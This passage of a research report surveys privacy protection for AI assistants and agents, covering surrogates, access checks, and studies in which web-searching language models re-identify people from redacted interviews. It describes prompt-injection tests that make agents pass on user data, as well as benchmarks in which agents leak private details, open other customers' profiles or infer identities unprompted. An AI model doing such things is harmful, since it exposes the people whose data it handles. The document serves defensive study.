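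A firm can compromise by using the department as the tweak in format-preserving encryption. Marrick then has one surrogate in accounts and another in deliveries. Software with the key can compute her surrogate for each department and search for all of them. This is easy for ten departments but hardly practical for a million documents that each have their own tweak. The search has to match exact words, because an embedding may barely distinguish one random name from another. Mușetoiu's system already runs a word search alongside the embedding search, but nobody in these studies tested it with surrogates.

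Replacing values after retrieval leaves the originals in the store and avoids creating a permanent link there. Within a prompt, each person must still have one surrogate so that the model can tell that the refund and the parcel belong to the same customer. The provider can therefore combine the three documents into one profile, but using new surrogates for the next question makes it harder to connect the two requests.

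Some newer systems build the profile in advance. *Exposing Privacy Risks in Graph Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) describes stores that search by entity and hold a network of people and things, each with a written description. In such a store, a consistent surrogate for Marrick would have its own entry, already containing details from all three documents.

### Who may see the originals

Accounts staff need Marrick's card details, the driver needs her name and address, and a visitor to the firm's website should see none of these. If they all use the same assistant, the software must determine which passages each person's question may retrieve, and then which surrogates in the answer to replace with the original values.

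Ordinary search software makes neither decision. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes a search that "does not know who is asking" and notes that early versions of several vector databases, the products that hold embeddings, had no login. *Don't Stir the Pot! Authorized Vector Data Retrieval via Access-Aware Indexing* (2026) describes the drawbacks of adding access rights. With one shared index, the search spends most of its time on passages the user isn't allowed to read, and it can miss relevant ones unless it checks many more candidates. A separate index for each role limits each search to permitted passages, but the firm has to store five copies of a passage that five roles can read.

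The firm shouldn't leave these decisions to the model. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) warns that once a passage is in a model's context, ordinary permission rules can hardly control what the model writes. *Role-Conditioned Refusals* (2025) cites a test in which even GPT-4.1, a strong model at the time, struggled to follow several interacting access rules. The software should therefore remove forbidden passages before the prompt reaches the model. In a store of linked records, it must check permissions again at each link, because a permitted record may lead to a forbidden one.

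Restoring the original values requires a separate access check. If the assistant uses a single account that may look up every value in the vault, the vault can't distinguish the driver's request from the accounts clerk's and will return the card number to either. The software has to pass on the user's identity, and the vault or key service has to apply that user's rights to each type of value. Otherwise, an extraction attack on a fully cleaned store could still yield real names.

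The software still needs to check passages even when its check on restoration is strict. If it refuses to restore Marrick's name for a website visitor, the answer can still mention the harbour master and her husband's operation.

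## Experiments on re-identifying people from the text that remains

After replacement, a letter still describes the writer's life, including any job, town or family event that the detector did not flag. To test whether the remaining text is enough to identify the writer, researchers give it to an attacker and count how often the attacker names the right person. In most recent tests, the attacker is a language model that can search the web.

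None of these tests used FPE or vault surrogates, but this matters little because the choice of surrogate doesn't change the surrounding text, as with Marrick's ticket. It does matter whether a surrogate repeats across records, and the best-known evidence on that comes from shopping data.

### Card purchases without names

*Unique in the shopping mall* (de Montjoye, Radaelli and colleagues, 2015), the credit card study behind NIST's warning about re-identification, used three months of purchases by 1.1 million card users in 10,000 shops. The data gave the shop, day and price of each purchase, but no names or account numbers. According to the MIT Media Lab's summary of the same name, all purchases on one card carried the same random number. A firm produces data of this kind when it replaces card numbers deterministically.

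Suppose somebody knows that Scott went to a bakery on 23 September and a restaurant on 24 September. If only one card in the data was used at both places on those days, it is Scott's, and its random number can be used to find his other purchases. The researchers drew purchases at random from each person's record and checked whether anyone else's record also contained them. Knowing the shop and day of four purchases was enough to single out 90 per cent of people. Knowing the approximate prices as well raised the risk of re-identification by 22 per cent on average.

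Making the data less precise gave limited protection. When the researchers widened each date to a 15-day window, grouped shops by the hundred and used only approximate prices, four purchases singled out fewer than 15 per cent of people, but ten purchases still singled out more than 80 per cent.

De Montjoye and colleagues measured how many people are unique in the data and didn't try to name anyone. An attacker would have to learn the four purchases elsewhere, such as from social media posts. The shared number would then link those four purchases to the person's others, as a repeated surrogate links Marrick's tickets.

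### Traits inferred from ordinary text

A computer can easily search a table of purchases, but drawing conclusions from text such as letters used to require a human reader. *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) was the first broad study of how well language models do this. The researchers gave models comments by real users of Reddit, a discussion site, and asked the models to infer the users' personal details, such as location and income.

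According to the survey *Privacy Issues in Large Language Models* (2023), the test covered 520 profiles, which people had labelled with eight kinds of detail. GPT-4's first guess was correct 84.6 per cent of the time. The labels served as the correct answers, so this score partly measures agreement with careful readers. The survey notes that people can make the same inferences, but the models worked at about a hundredth of the cost and 240 times as fast. Their main effect is therefore to make it affordable to do this for every letter in an archive.

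Staab and colleagues also found that anonymising the text first was ineffective against these inferences. A town, an occupation and an approximate age do not directly name a person, but studies published in 2026 test whether such details can be used to identify someone.

### Interviews matched to publications

In December 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published 1,250 interviews in which an AI asked professionals how they use AI at work. Anthropic had redacted some details. Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, examined the 125 interviews with scientists, who had each described a recent research project. One language model picked out the 24 interviews that mentioned published work. Another searched the web for the publications and rated its confidence in each match.

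Seven interviews had a match with the highest rating. Li compared these transcripts with the publications and accepted six, a quarter of the 24 and about 5 per cent of all 125. In the seventh case, the project was probably still under review, so the match may become certain once the paper appears. Some of the matches were theses, which have a single author, whereas a paper with several authors only narrows the interviewee down to one of them. Each attempt took about four minutes and cost less than 50 US cents.

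Some scientists had criticised their collaborators or admitted doubting their own technical skills. Li told Anthropic about the matches a day after the release and suggested withdrawing the data, at least temporarily. Anthropic replied that participants had agreed to have their raw transcripts published, and that the redaction was "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". But Li points out that the script for the general workforce interviews included a statement that nothing interviewees shared would be personally attributed to them.

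### Anonymisation tools compared

Krčo and colleagues compared 12 anonymisation tools in RAT-Bench, a test built on US census records. They took traits such as date of birth, state, occupation and marital status from the records of 100 people, and gave each person an invented direct identifier, such as a phone number. GPT-4.1 then wrote a medical conversation, a chatbot exchange or a meeting transcript that contained these details. After each tool had cleaned the texts, GPT-4.1 tried to recover the details without web search.

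The researchers counted a person as re-identified if the attacker recovered the direct identifier, or if fewer than five people in the United States were likely to share the recovered traits. The table gives the percentage of people re-identified, with separate columns for details written in standard form, written in an unusual form such as slang or odd formatting, and only implied.

| Cleaning method | Standard form | Unusual form | Implied |
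|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 98 | 32 |
| Presidio, Microsoft's free tool | 41 | 77 | 30 |
| Azure, Microsoft's commercial service | 22 | 33 | 21 |
| GPT-4.1 with a prompt published by Anthropic | 26 | 58 | 19 |
| Average of the 12 tools | 44 | 69 | 28 |

When details were in standard form, the tools caught most direct identifiers, and the remaining risk came mainly from combinations of traits. Azure lowered the risk most, but often by removing harmless text. On a smaller set of texts in standard form, Presidio left 48 per cent of people re-identifiable in English, 88 per cent in Spanish and 86 per cent in Chinese. Azure and GPT-4.1 did about equally well in all three.

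Krčo and colleagues also tested a later tool by Staab's group, in which one model guesses a person's traits from the text and another rewrites the text until the guesses fail. When given the exact list of traits to hide, the tool cut re-identification from standard-form texts to 2 per cent. With the list that Presidio uses, the rate was 56 per cent. The tool's protection depends on what its user lists, so it could miss details such as "harbour master", which the boat-parts firm didn't think to list.

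The low figures in the last column are partly due to a weak attacker. Even on untouched text, GPT-4.1 re-identified only 32 per cent of people from implied details, and a stronger attacker might re-identify many more. The researchers tried newer models, but GPT-5, for example, often refused to guess.

### What web search adds

Li couldn't measure how many scientists the attack had missed, because the dataset doesn't include their identities. For *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) therefore created interviews whose subjects they knew. They found 822 people who had introduced themselves on a Reddit forum for public question sessions and linked to pages about themselves. A language model used facts from those pages to write a fictional interview with each person about AI at work. The researchers removed personal names and other direct identifiers. Human raters could not tell these interviews from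 real ones.

The attackers were 15 combinations of models and settings, 11 of which could search the web. The searches excluded the forum where the researchers had found the people. The five best attackers each named 47 to 48 per cent of the 822 people.

Three models also ran without web search and still named 15 to 28 per cent of the people from what they had learned in training. The researchers traced how search helped one of these models, Kimi K3. In 22 per cent of the interviews, it searched for the right name before any page had shown it, so it was checking a guess. When they reran the model on these interviews without search, it still named 81 per cent of the people. In another 19 per cent of the interviews, the name first appeared on a page, and without search the model named only a quarter of those people.

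Search therefore matters most for people the model doesn't already know. No model is likely to have memorised the harbour master of a town of 4,000, but a search for the harbour office would find her. The difficult part is finding the right page. When the person's name appeared in the search results, the models identified them correctly 91 per cent of the time, but no attacker got the name into its results for more than 53 per cent of the interviews.

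Web search also helps an attacker know which answers to trust. Kimi K3 gave high-confidence answers for 39 per cent of the interviews with search and 12 per cent without it, and about nine in ten or more of those answers were right in both cases. Among the six strongest attackers with search, 18 to 45 per cent of all suggested names were right, compared with 89 to 97 per cent of those marked as high-confidence. An attacker with thousands of letters could keep only the high-confidence answers and check very little by hand.

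### Defences against attackers that search

Wen and Li tested defences on 143 of their interviews that at least one attacker had solved. The table gives the average success rate of 12 attackers after each change.

| Change | Share of characters changed | Average success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 75.1% |
| Presidio | 0.42% | 62.0% |
| Presidio, then paraphrasing | 1.50% | 45.9% |
| Removing phrases that had helped earlier attackers | 2.64% | 35.1% |
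| Replacing true details with plausible false ones | 0.85% | 34.2% |
| Telling the attacker not to identify anyone | 0% | 21.6% |

Presidio did little because a person's role, project and dates are mostly described in ordinary words. After it had run, at least one attacker still named 85.3 per cent of the people. Wen and Li trained a small model to find identifying phrases, using records of earlier attacks, including the attackers' searches. Removing the phrases it marked worked much better, though they didn't measure how useful the remaining text was.

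False details worked about as well, but the researchers had a list of true facts about each person to work from, which a firm may not have for its customers. Some attackers noticed that the false details contradicted the rest of the interview, assumed these were transcription errors and named the right person anyway.

The instruction in the last row doesn't protect people from an attacker who ignores it. It could help a firm whose own assistant reads cleaned tickets, but models followed it unevenly. Two models named nobody correctly, while Llama 4 Maverick did slightly better at naming people than it had without the instruction. In 37 per cent of the answers that withheld a name, the model's search results had already included the right one, which may then remain in the assistant's logs.

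*LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* (Li, Wen and Li, 2026) extends the idea of learning from attacks with a system called AURA. A model with web search first tries to identify the writer from the original text and records which clues helped. Another model turns these clues into a list of things to hide, such as the person's research area. AURA then rewrites the text using this list and compares the result with the original to find the phrases that changed. It writes several sets of replacements for those phrases only and chooses the set that reveals least. If two sets are equally safe, it chooses the more useful one.

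In Marrick's ticket, AURA might replace "the harbour master in Port Carrow" with "employed at a port" and describe the heart operation as a family illness, which would still let the firm refund the payment.

The researchers tested AURA on 53 of the real Anthropic interviews, all of which an earlier attack had already linked to a person or a small group. The attackers were GPT-5.1, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3 Flash, each with web search. To measure how useful the altered text remained, the researchers paired facts about each interviewee's background with facts about how that person used AI. They counted a pair as kept if a model could recover both facts from the altered text. The re-identification ranges cover all three attackers, and the ranges for AURA also cover several versions of it.

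| Method | People re-identified, of 53 | Pairs of facts kept |
|---|---|---|
| Presidio | 26–40 | 95.6% |
| One rewrite, detailed instructions | 23–33 | 96.5% |
| One rewrite, short instructions | 11–18 | 87.0% |
| Repeated rewriting, Staab's tool | 10–12 | 66.3% |
| AURA, fixed list of eight traits | 3–14 | 72.7–74.7% |
| AURA, list adapted to each interview | 0–7 | 69.4–76.1% |
| Word-by-word noise with DP, ε = 10 | 0 | 0% |
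| Word-by-word noise with DP, ε = 140 | 4–10 | 59.3% |

The adaptive versions of AURA gave the best protection of any method that left the text readable. Two of these versions used a fourth model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, to find the clues, so they were not tailored to the attackers they faced. Because the samples are small, the true success rate could still be nearly 7 per cent when none of 53 attempts succeeded, and about 25 per cent when seven did.

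AURA kept about 95 to 98 per cent of the facts about how people used AI, but only about 70 to 75 per cent of the facts about their backgrounds. It therefore suits a study of working habits but is a poor choice for one that compares professions.

AURA has to search the web for clues taken from the original text. A firm that wants to hide its tickets from an outside provider would therefore have to run that model itself, and a search engine would still receive the queries.

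### Replacing phrases or rewriting the whole story

Replacing detected phrases leaves the sequence of events intact, which is a particular problem in psychiatry, where a patient's history may be recognisable without any names. In *Anonpsy*, Lim and Kim (2026) compared replacement with rewriting on 90 published psychiatric teaching cases. Their system first turns a case into a network of symptoms, diagnoses and treatments with their relative dates. It then changes details such as the patient's age, occupation and life events, but keeps the order of events and the medical links. Finally, a language model writes a new account from the altered network.

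Lim and Kim scored how close in meaning each version was to the original, where 1 is identical. They also had GPT-5 diagnose the patient from each version and scored how well its answers matched the published diagnoses.

| Version | Similarity to the original | Diagnosis score |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | 0.665 |
| Names and other identifiers masked | 0.902 | 0.618 |
| Rewritten freely by a language model | 0.796 | 0.554 |
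| Anonpsy | 0.718 | 0.567 |

Masking kept more of both the medical content and the story. Anonpsy changed the story most, yet scored slightly better on diagnosis than free rewriting, which can alter symptoms by accident. For example, a model may turn a patient's belief that he is being persecuted into a belief that he is exceptionally important.

Five psychiatrists also rated, from 1 to 5, the risk that somebody who knew the patient would recognise the case. Anonpsy's versions averaged 1.54, and versions by a language model carefully instructed to change identifying details averaged 2.80. The psychiatrists didn't rate the masked versions. Two of them gave one Anonpsy case a 3 because it involved Lyme disease, which is so unusual in psychiatry that colleagues might recognise the patient from the diagnosis alone. Nobody tried to find a real patient, so these ratings are informed opinions about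 risk.

Rewriting makes parts of the account false, which the diagnosis score doesn't measure. A student can learn from a case with an invented job and age for the patient, but a customer service team can't work from a letter that changes which part was ordered. AURA's more general phrases cause fewer such errors. Human raters found false information in 13 per cent of its passages, compared with half of those from a single rewrite with short instructions, though they judged only 16 of the latter.

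### Why the success rates are hard to compare

The four studies that measured re-identification in 2026 report very different rates, largely because they began with different people.

| Study | Texts | Attacker | Web search | Re-identified after redaction | Source of the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li | 24 real interviews with scientists | A language model agent | Yes | 6 of 24 | Li compared transcripts and publications |
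| Krčo and colleagues | Texts about 100 people drawn from census records | GPT-4.1 | No | 41% after Presidio, standard form | Known in advance |
| Li and colleagues | 53 real interviews solved before | Three models | Yes | 26–40 of 53 after Presidio | Experts reviewed an earlier attack |
| Wen and Li | 822 synthetic interviews about real people | 15 combinations of models and settings | With and without | 47–48%, best five attackers | Known in advance |

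No participant in the real interviews has confirmed a match. Li relied on close agreement between the transcript and the publication, which is strong evidence when several unusual details coincide. Li and colleagues counted an attack as successful if it identified the same person as an earlier attack whose answer had been reviewed. If that earlier answer was wrong, a later attack that made the same mistake would count as a success.

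Wen and Li ran an attack on all 1,250 Anthropic interviews and repeated it whenever the model confidently named a person. They accepted a match only if the same person came up in at least three of four runs. Of the 72 interviews that reached this stage, only 42 passed. A second kind of attack added one more, bringing the total to 43, or 3.4 per cent of the dataset. Repetition removes lucky guesses, but it does not remove errors caused by a misleading web page that turns up in every run.

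Wrong answers also do harm, because a stranger may appear to be the author of someone else's complaints or medical history. When the right person was in the search results but the model chose somebody else, it named a specific wrong person 82 per cent of the time.

General knowledge affects the studies differently. In Krčo and colleagues' test, an attacker can guess that an American patient is a US citizen without reading the text. Such guesses add little to the score, because common traits barely narrow down the population. In Wen and Li's test, a model may recognise a well-known person from a few career details, as the results without search show. That person is at risk, but the test overstates the risk for customers absent from the model's training data.

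Three of the studies also selected people who were easier to identify. The census profiles had combinations of traits that were nearly unique in the United States. Wen and Li tested defences only on interviews whose subjects somebody had already identified, so the average success rate without any defence was 75 per cent, compared with 48 per cent for the best attackers on the full set. The 53 interviews in the AURA test are about 4 per cent of the 1,250 that Anthropic published. An attacker who named 40 of them after Presidio had identified about 3 per cent of all interviewees. The AURA comparison also has no result for the unaltered interviews, so some of the apparent protection may come from attacks that would have failed on a repeat attempt even without a defence.

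Wen and Li's subjects had all sought public attention at least once, and many were journalists, filmmakers or company founders. Most customers of a boat-parts firm have much less about them on the web. The 3.4 per cent rate among the real interviewees, who were mostly ordinary professionals, is probably closer to what such a firm should expect. However, that attack used smaller models than the strongest in the later test, and the rate counts only confirmed matches.

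Less famous people can also be easier to identify. On average, the attackers confidently and correctly named 51 per cent of professors but only 6 per cent of actors. A professor's university, field and publications are on public websites and together usually fit one person, whereas many actors can share the credits of one film. Marrick is not famous, but her job and town fit only her, so her risk is probably closer to a professor's. A customer who only complains about a late parcel is much harder to identify.

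A firm can test its own letters with better information than researchers usually have, because it already knows who wrote them. It can clean a sample, have several models with web search try to name the writers, and count the right and wrong names. Li and colleagues recommend using several attackers, since one may miss risks that another finds. Wen and Li recommend checking what the models found as well as what they answered. The test sends parts of the letters to a search engine, so the firm needs to choose the sample carefully.

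### Data behind access controls

Anyone could download the Anthropic interviews. Hallaj, Heinke and colleagues (2025), in *Open Data Sharing in Clinical Research and Participants Privacy*, consider it very unlikely that outsiders will re-identify participants in clinical research. Usually only the investigators who collected the data hold the link between records and names. Projects can also restrict who sees the data. Under controlled access, a committee reviews each application. In an enclave, approved researchers analyse the data inside a secure system and can't take it out. These restrictions cause delays and exclude people who don't belong to a trusted institution.

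Hallaj and colleagues accept that AI weakens part of this argument. Models can match two records from the same person using retinal images or heart recordings, with reported accuracies of 95 to 99 per cent for retinal images. Naming that person still requires a separate list linking images to names, which outsiders rarely have.

Text is different because the information that links it to a person is often public, as it is for Marrick's ticket. Access controls reduce the number of people who can try to re-identify someone and make misuse easier to trace, but they don't make the ticket any harder to recognise for people allowed to read it. An enclave may block web searches, but an analyst can remember the job and the town and look them up at home.

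An authorised reader could also re-identify people without setting out to. Wen and Li cite work by Myeongseob Ko and colleagues in which language model agents worked out people's identities during ordinary analysis tasks, without being told to. An assistant with access to both a firm's cleaned tickets and web search could do the same while staying within the firm's access controls.

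## Deployed assistants and agents: surrogates in tool calls

An agent's model can plan a refund using the surrogate CARD_1 while an intermediary program, the restoring layer, handles the real card number. Rebooking a flight takes more tool calls, so the layer has to repeatedly replace surrogates with real values in the calls and real values with surrogates in the results.

### A flight rebooking without the card number

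Suppose Marrick has booked a flight for 9 September with the card in her support ticket. The hospital then schedules her husband's operation for that date, so she asks the airline's assistant to move the flight.

1. The model calls the booking system, which returns her name, her card number, the flight and a £60 change fee.
2. The restoring layer replaces her name with NAME_1 and the card number with CARD_1, keeps both pairs in a table, and passes the altered record to the model.
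3. The model searches for later flights, picks one on 16 September and writes a call that charges £60 to CARD_1.
4. The layer looks up CARD_1, checks that the payment service may receive card numbers, and sends the call with 4111 1111 1111 1111 in it.
5. The payment service returns a receipt that repeats the card number, and the layer puts CARD_1 back before the model reads it.
6. The model writes a confirmation to NAME_1, and the layer restores the name for Marrick.

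The model never sees the card number. It does read her destination, both dates and the reason for the change.

Anthropic's *Code execution with MCP*, a post from November 2025, describes this design for agents that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting agents to other software. In its example, an agent copies customers' contact details from a Google spreadsheet into a customer database. The MCP client, the program that carries messages between the model and the tools, replaces the names, phone numbers and e-mail addresses before the model sees them, then looks up the originals when the agent calls the database.

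Surrogates suit copying tasks because the model only has to repeat a label in the right place. Anthropic notes that models can make mistakes when they copy long documents between tools. A short label leaves less to get wrong. The client can also enforce fixed rules about where each kind of data may go. Anthropic presents this as something developers can build and gives no figures for how reliably it works.

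For some tasks that need the value itself, the post also suggests having the agent write a short program that runs on the real data in a separate environment and returns only a result. Such a program could compare Marrick's date of birth with the age limit for a cheaper fare and return "yes" or "no". The environment then needs protection too, and the program must not print the date.

### A platform that turned masking off for agents

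Salesforce, which sells customer databases to businesses, has a masking layer for its language model features. According to its training page *Explore LLM Data Masking*, the software replaces the name of the first person mentioned in a prompt with the placeholder Person_0, but masking is disabled for agents. It is still available for built-in features such as suggested replies to customers, according to Salesforce's *Meet the Einstein Trust Layer*.

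Salesforce's *LLM Data Masking* reports that masking slowed agents down and interfered with planning and carrying out their tasks, and that many customers reported less accurate answers. In the company's example, an agent has to look up one account and list similar ones, but it can't judge similarity without the first account's details. Consistent surrogates would show that two accounts are in the same city, but not that two accounts are in nearby cities, such as Leeds and Bradford.

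Salesforce gives no figures for the lost accuracy. Instead of masking, it relies on agreements that bar model providers from keeping customer data, limits on what agents may read and do, and a plan to host Anthropic's Claude models inside its own network. Under the agreements, the provider can still read the real values, and Salesforce must trust it not to keep them. Hosting the models would remove the outside provider, but the models would still receive the real values.

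Other accounts of the product can mislead customers about whether masking covers agents. Härtfelder's *Salesforce*, a news article about the company's security for AI agents, describes the layer as removing personal data before outside models receive it. PromptArmor, a security firm, recommends masking in *One key way Salesforce mitigates AI risk* as a defence against hostile instructions hidden in text. If the training pages are current, a business that follows this advice for its Salesforce agents gets no masking.

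### Which surrogates agents can work with

Outside researchers have measured how much surrogates hinder agents, though on their own systems, not Salesforce's. *SlotGuard* (Xia and Park, 2026) studied programming agents that handle file paths and access keys. Its system keeps a path's folder structure and file type but hides the revealing parts, and it replaces an access key with a random string in the same format. The table gives the percentage of 200 test tasks that each model completed.

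| Model | Original text | Generic labels | Typed placeholders | SlotGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 100 | 2.5 | 38.5 | 89.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100 | 2.5 | 20.5 | 98.0 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 100 | 2.5 | 21.5 | 100 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 93.5 | 2.5 | 31.5 | 93.5 |

A generic label such as PATH failed almost completely, partly because nothing links it to one file. The typed placeholders could be restored, but they no longer looked like paths or keys, and the models often treated them as missing values or put them into commands that didn't run. The methods ranked in the same order on 160 tasks adapted from a simulated software company, although those tasks tested only whether the model picked the right file.

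Made-up values did worse in a test of writing tasks. *BodhiPromptShield* (Ma, Wu and Yan, 2026) ran an agent on 200 tasks from PrivacyLens, in which an agent has to write something, such as a message, without giving away a secret. Helpfulness, on a scale from 0 to 3, was 2.42 with no protection, 2.21 with typed placeholders and 1.69 with plausible dummy values. Ma and colleagues explain that the agent acted on the false details. The best surrogate probably depends on whether the agent has to operate software, where a command needs a path of the right shape, or write to people, where an invented name or date makes the message wrong.

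Tools can reject surrogates too. If a booking form checks the last digit of a card number before the restoring layer has put the real number back, it will refuse about nine in ten random sixteen-digit surrogates. Some tools can't work without the real value. *ToolPrivacyBench* (2026) notes that an identity check may need an identity number and a notification service may need a phone number. Its scoring therefore penalises an agent that withholds a value from a tool authorised to receive it.

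### Text and screens that get past the detector

An agent reads far more than its user types, and any tool result can contain a value that the detector misses. *ToolMinimize* (2026) puts the number of tool calls per request at 5 to 20.

Xia and Park found an exposed access key in their own session logs. A debugging command had printed a running program's full command line, including the key, and the agent's software added this output to the text sent to the model's provider. Ordinary scanners easily miss a key in such a place. In their tests with 852 planted keys, typed placeholders failed to hide the 200 keys (23.5 per cent) that appeared in pieces. The researchers' full system, which tracks links between fragments, hid all 200.

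Sensitive data is harder to protect when an agent operates a phone or computer through its screen, because the software has to find sensitive values in pictures. An address may appear in full on one screen and in two separate boxes on the next. *PrivacyGuard* (Yuan and Li, 2026) adds a layer that recognises such fragments as parts of one address and gives them the same surrogate. The model can ask for one part, such as the city, and the layer fills it in on the user's device without revealing it to the model.

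PrivacyGuard leaked 34 to 83 per cent fewer values than the closest earlier system, depending on the language and the model that tried to read them. In two sets of runs on 30 Android tasks that required referring to a hidden value, agents completed 17 and 20 tasks, compared with 8 and 7 when the software reused surrogates only for exact repeats.

*GUIGuard-Bench* (2026) reports a similar loss when researchers masked parts of every screenshot a phone agent saw. Results improved when the researchers left the values a task needed visible, but they stayed below those for unmasked screens. The researchers blame the detector, which missed some private details and covered harmless ones that the agent needed.

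### Memory that links sessions

An agent may keep notes so that it can continue a task later or remember a customer. Ma and colleagues followed identifiers from 300 documents through a scripted agent's searches, notes and tool calls, and found the most in the notes. Without protection, every identifier appeared there. Microsoft's Presidio reduced this to 60.1 per cent, and the researchers' own trained detector reduced it to 3.4 per cent but also removed about a fifth of the harmless text.

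It also matters when the layer restores the values. When it restored them while the agent was still planning, 51.0 per cent of protected values were readable in the text it released, compared with 1.6 per cent when it waited for the authorised tool call. This difference follows directly from the design, so a better test is what the agent wrote before the authorised step. Identifiers appeared there 4.8 per cent of the time with early restoring and 2.7 per cent with late restoring. Ma and colleagues say late restoring lowered helpfulness by 0.11 points, but their table gives it the higher score, 2.26 against 2.15. This difference is small enough to be chance.

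Keeping surrogates consistent over months is harder. SlotGuard uses a new key for every session, and PrivacyGuard discards its table when the user's goal changes, so nobody can match surrogates directly from one session to the next. But a note containing CARD_1 is useless next month if the table is gone. If the firm keeps the table, CARD_1 works again and links all of Marrick's requests. Either way, notes about the harbour master's husband would connect her sessions even without surrogates.

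Another option is to filter an agent's notes. *Purpose IR* (2026) describes a system that keeps only what the user's purpose requires in the agent's stored working state. The system scored 99.6 per cent for privacy and completed 83.3 per cent of the tasks. A simpler method that selected relevant fields scored 24.4 per cent on a measure that requires both privacy and success.

### The restoring layer as a target

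The restoring layer stores the original values and is authorised to release them. A thief who copies its table gets those values without having to break any encryption or fool a model. Ma and colleagues count a stolen table as a complete failure for the sessions it covers.

An attacker may also obtain a value without breaking into the layer, by planting malicious instructions that make the agent e-mail CARD_1 to a stranger. If the layer restores surrogates for every tool, the e-mail would contain the real card number.

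Ma and colleagues tested this danger with AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks in which hostile instructions appear among the data an agent reads. Across 74 combinations of a task and an instruction to pass on the user's data, the attack succeeded in 74.3 per cent without protection, in 68.9 per cent when the layer restored values for anyone, and in 63.5 per cent when it restored them only for recipients named by the user. With so few cases, even the larger reduction could be due to chance, since its 95 per cent interval runs from a fall of 23.0 percentage points to a rise of 1.4.

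An attack counts as successful here if the agent carried out the hostile instruction, but with the layer in place the attacker usually received a placeholder. In the banking tasks, real values reached a tool in at most 8.3 per cent of the protected cases, while restoring values for legitimate use worked in 85 to 100 per cent. The agent ran on an open model with 32 billion parameters, so the rates may differ for stronger models. The results fit the general argument that surrogates limit what a misled agent can give away but don't stop it from being misled.

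Other systems make fewer or different checks. SlotGuard restores a value only if the surrogate is in the session's table, has the right type and stays within the permitted area. It rejected all 64 invalid requests that Xia and Park made up to test it, but in a separate set of 24 difficult inputs it let through a path to a file outside that area. PrivacyGuard leaves the choice of destination to the agent's own software. Yuan and Li also exclude the case of a provider that deliberately varies its instructions and learns from the results.

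A rule that only the payment service may receive card numbers would stop the e-mail, but a misled agent could still use the payment service to pay the attacker.

### Payment tokens for agents

The card networks deal with that problem by limiting what a surrogate can buy. Visa describes tokenised card credentials bound to one agent. The user approves an instruction with a passkey, a login credential stored on their device. The agent then fetches a credential for a specific amount and merchant, which it enters in the merchant's ordinary checkout form or sends through other software. Visa checks the agent's request against the approved instruction and compares the merchant's request with the agent's.

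With CARD_1, the airline's own layer turns the surrogate into a card number. With a network token, the merchant receives the token itself, and the card network keeps the link to the card. If a thief copies the token from the agent's log, it should work only for that purchase. Even if these checks work as documented, hostile text could still lead the agent to buy the wrong item from the intended merchant.

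Mastercard announced a similar scheme in April 2025. According to Mastercard (2025), agents must register and pass verification before they can pay, and users control what the agents may buy. Fourez (2025), in *Scaling agentic commerce with trust*, explains that the tokens fit standard card fields, so merchants' existing checkout forms accept them. Banks wanted format-preserving encryption for the same reason.

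PYMNTS's *Visa Credentials Reach 5.2 Billion as Network Expands Into Agentic Commerce* (2026) reports that Visa had nearly 50 AI partners in production in October 2026 and expected to double that number in the following months. Visa requires developers to register before they go live so that it can validate an agent's signature when the agent requests a credential.

Payment tokens hide the card number but not the purchase. With the user's consent, Visa also offers agents information drawn from the user's past spending to improve their suggestions. An agent may therefore have access to a great deal of information about the user even when a token protects the card number.

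### What agents disclose in ordinary words

Benchmarks from 2026 suggest that agents are least careful with this kind of information. *AgentCIScope* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 agents 936 office and travel tasks that they could complete without disclosing certain private details. The agents had access to realistic e-mail, calendar, document and booking software filled with invented data. In one example, an agent was asked to update a hiring manager about a candidate and included the candidate's background check.

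The share of tasks with at least one leak ranged from 32.5 per cent for Claude Opus 5 in Anthropic's Claude Code to 94.4 per cent for Gemini 3.8 Flash in Google's agent software. All the agents completed more than 93 per cent of the tasks, so those that leaked less weren't just refusing to act. The software around the model also mattered, since Claude Opus 5 leaked in 43.6 per cent of tasks when run in a different program, OpenClaw. Guo and colleagues kept only tasks in which another agent had already leaked something, so these rates overstate what an ordinary user should expect, and the differences between types of information are more useful.

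| Type of information | Average share leaked |
|---|---|
| Credit card details | 17.1% |
| US social security numbers | 29.4% |
| Booking details | 76.5% |
| Personal preferences | 84.7% |

The agents had no surrogates in these tests. Surrogates would help most with card and social security numbers, which have fixed formats and which the agents already protected best. They would help less with booking details that the assistant needs to read, such as Marrick's new flight date.

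Masking one tool's output also does little if the agent can get the same record unmasked from another tool. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) tested 13 agents in 1,131 customer service conversations where a lookup returned the requester's details along with a second customer's masked details. In the 743 conversations that followed the intended path, no agent disclosed a full value or changed the wrong account. All such errors came from 199 conversations in which the agent had opened the other customer's profile. Even on the intended path, agents named the other customer's street in 532 of the 680 conversations scored for this.

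Ma and colleagues asked people whether they could still work out a sensitive fact from protected text. In a sample of 102 cases, the share rated as inferable fell from 100 per cent without protection to between 24 and 53 per cent, depending on the method. Replacement therefore hid some facts as well as names. An automated judge given the same text agreed with the human ratings barely more often than chance, so benchmarks that rely on such judges need checking against human ratings.

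### Untested combinations

None of these studies tested Anthropic's design, Salesforce's masking or the card networks' tokens in live use. They mostly used invented data, and Xia and Park say that nobody has yet tested their system on real work records or against a capable attacker who tries to reconstruct hidden values from the context. Public knowledge of attacks on layers that restore hidden values comes mostly from small tests like the AgentDojo one, which give little evidence of how often real attackers have tried.

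Format-preserving encryption has had even less testing in agents. *Veil-Then-Reveal* (2026), which combines it with made-up values in ordinary chat, restored every surrogate that the model repeated exactly, but didn't cover tool calls, images or long-term memory. There is still no measurement of how often a model alters a surrogate during a chain of 20 calls. A vault lookup would usually fail on an altered surrogate, but unpadded FF1 would decrypt it to a different number, so the airline could try to charge £60 to a stranger.

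## European data protection law

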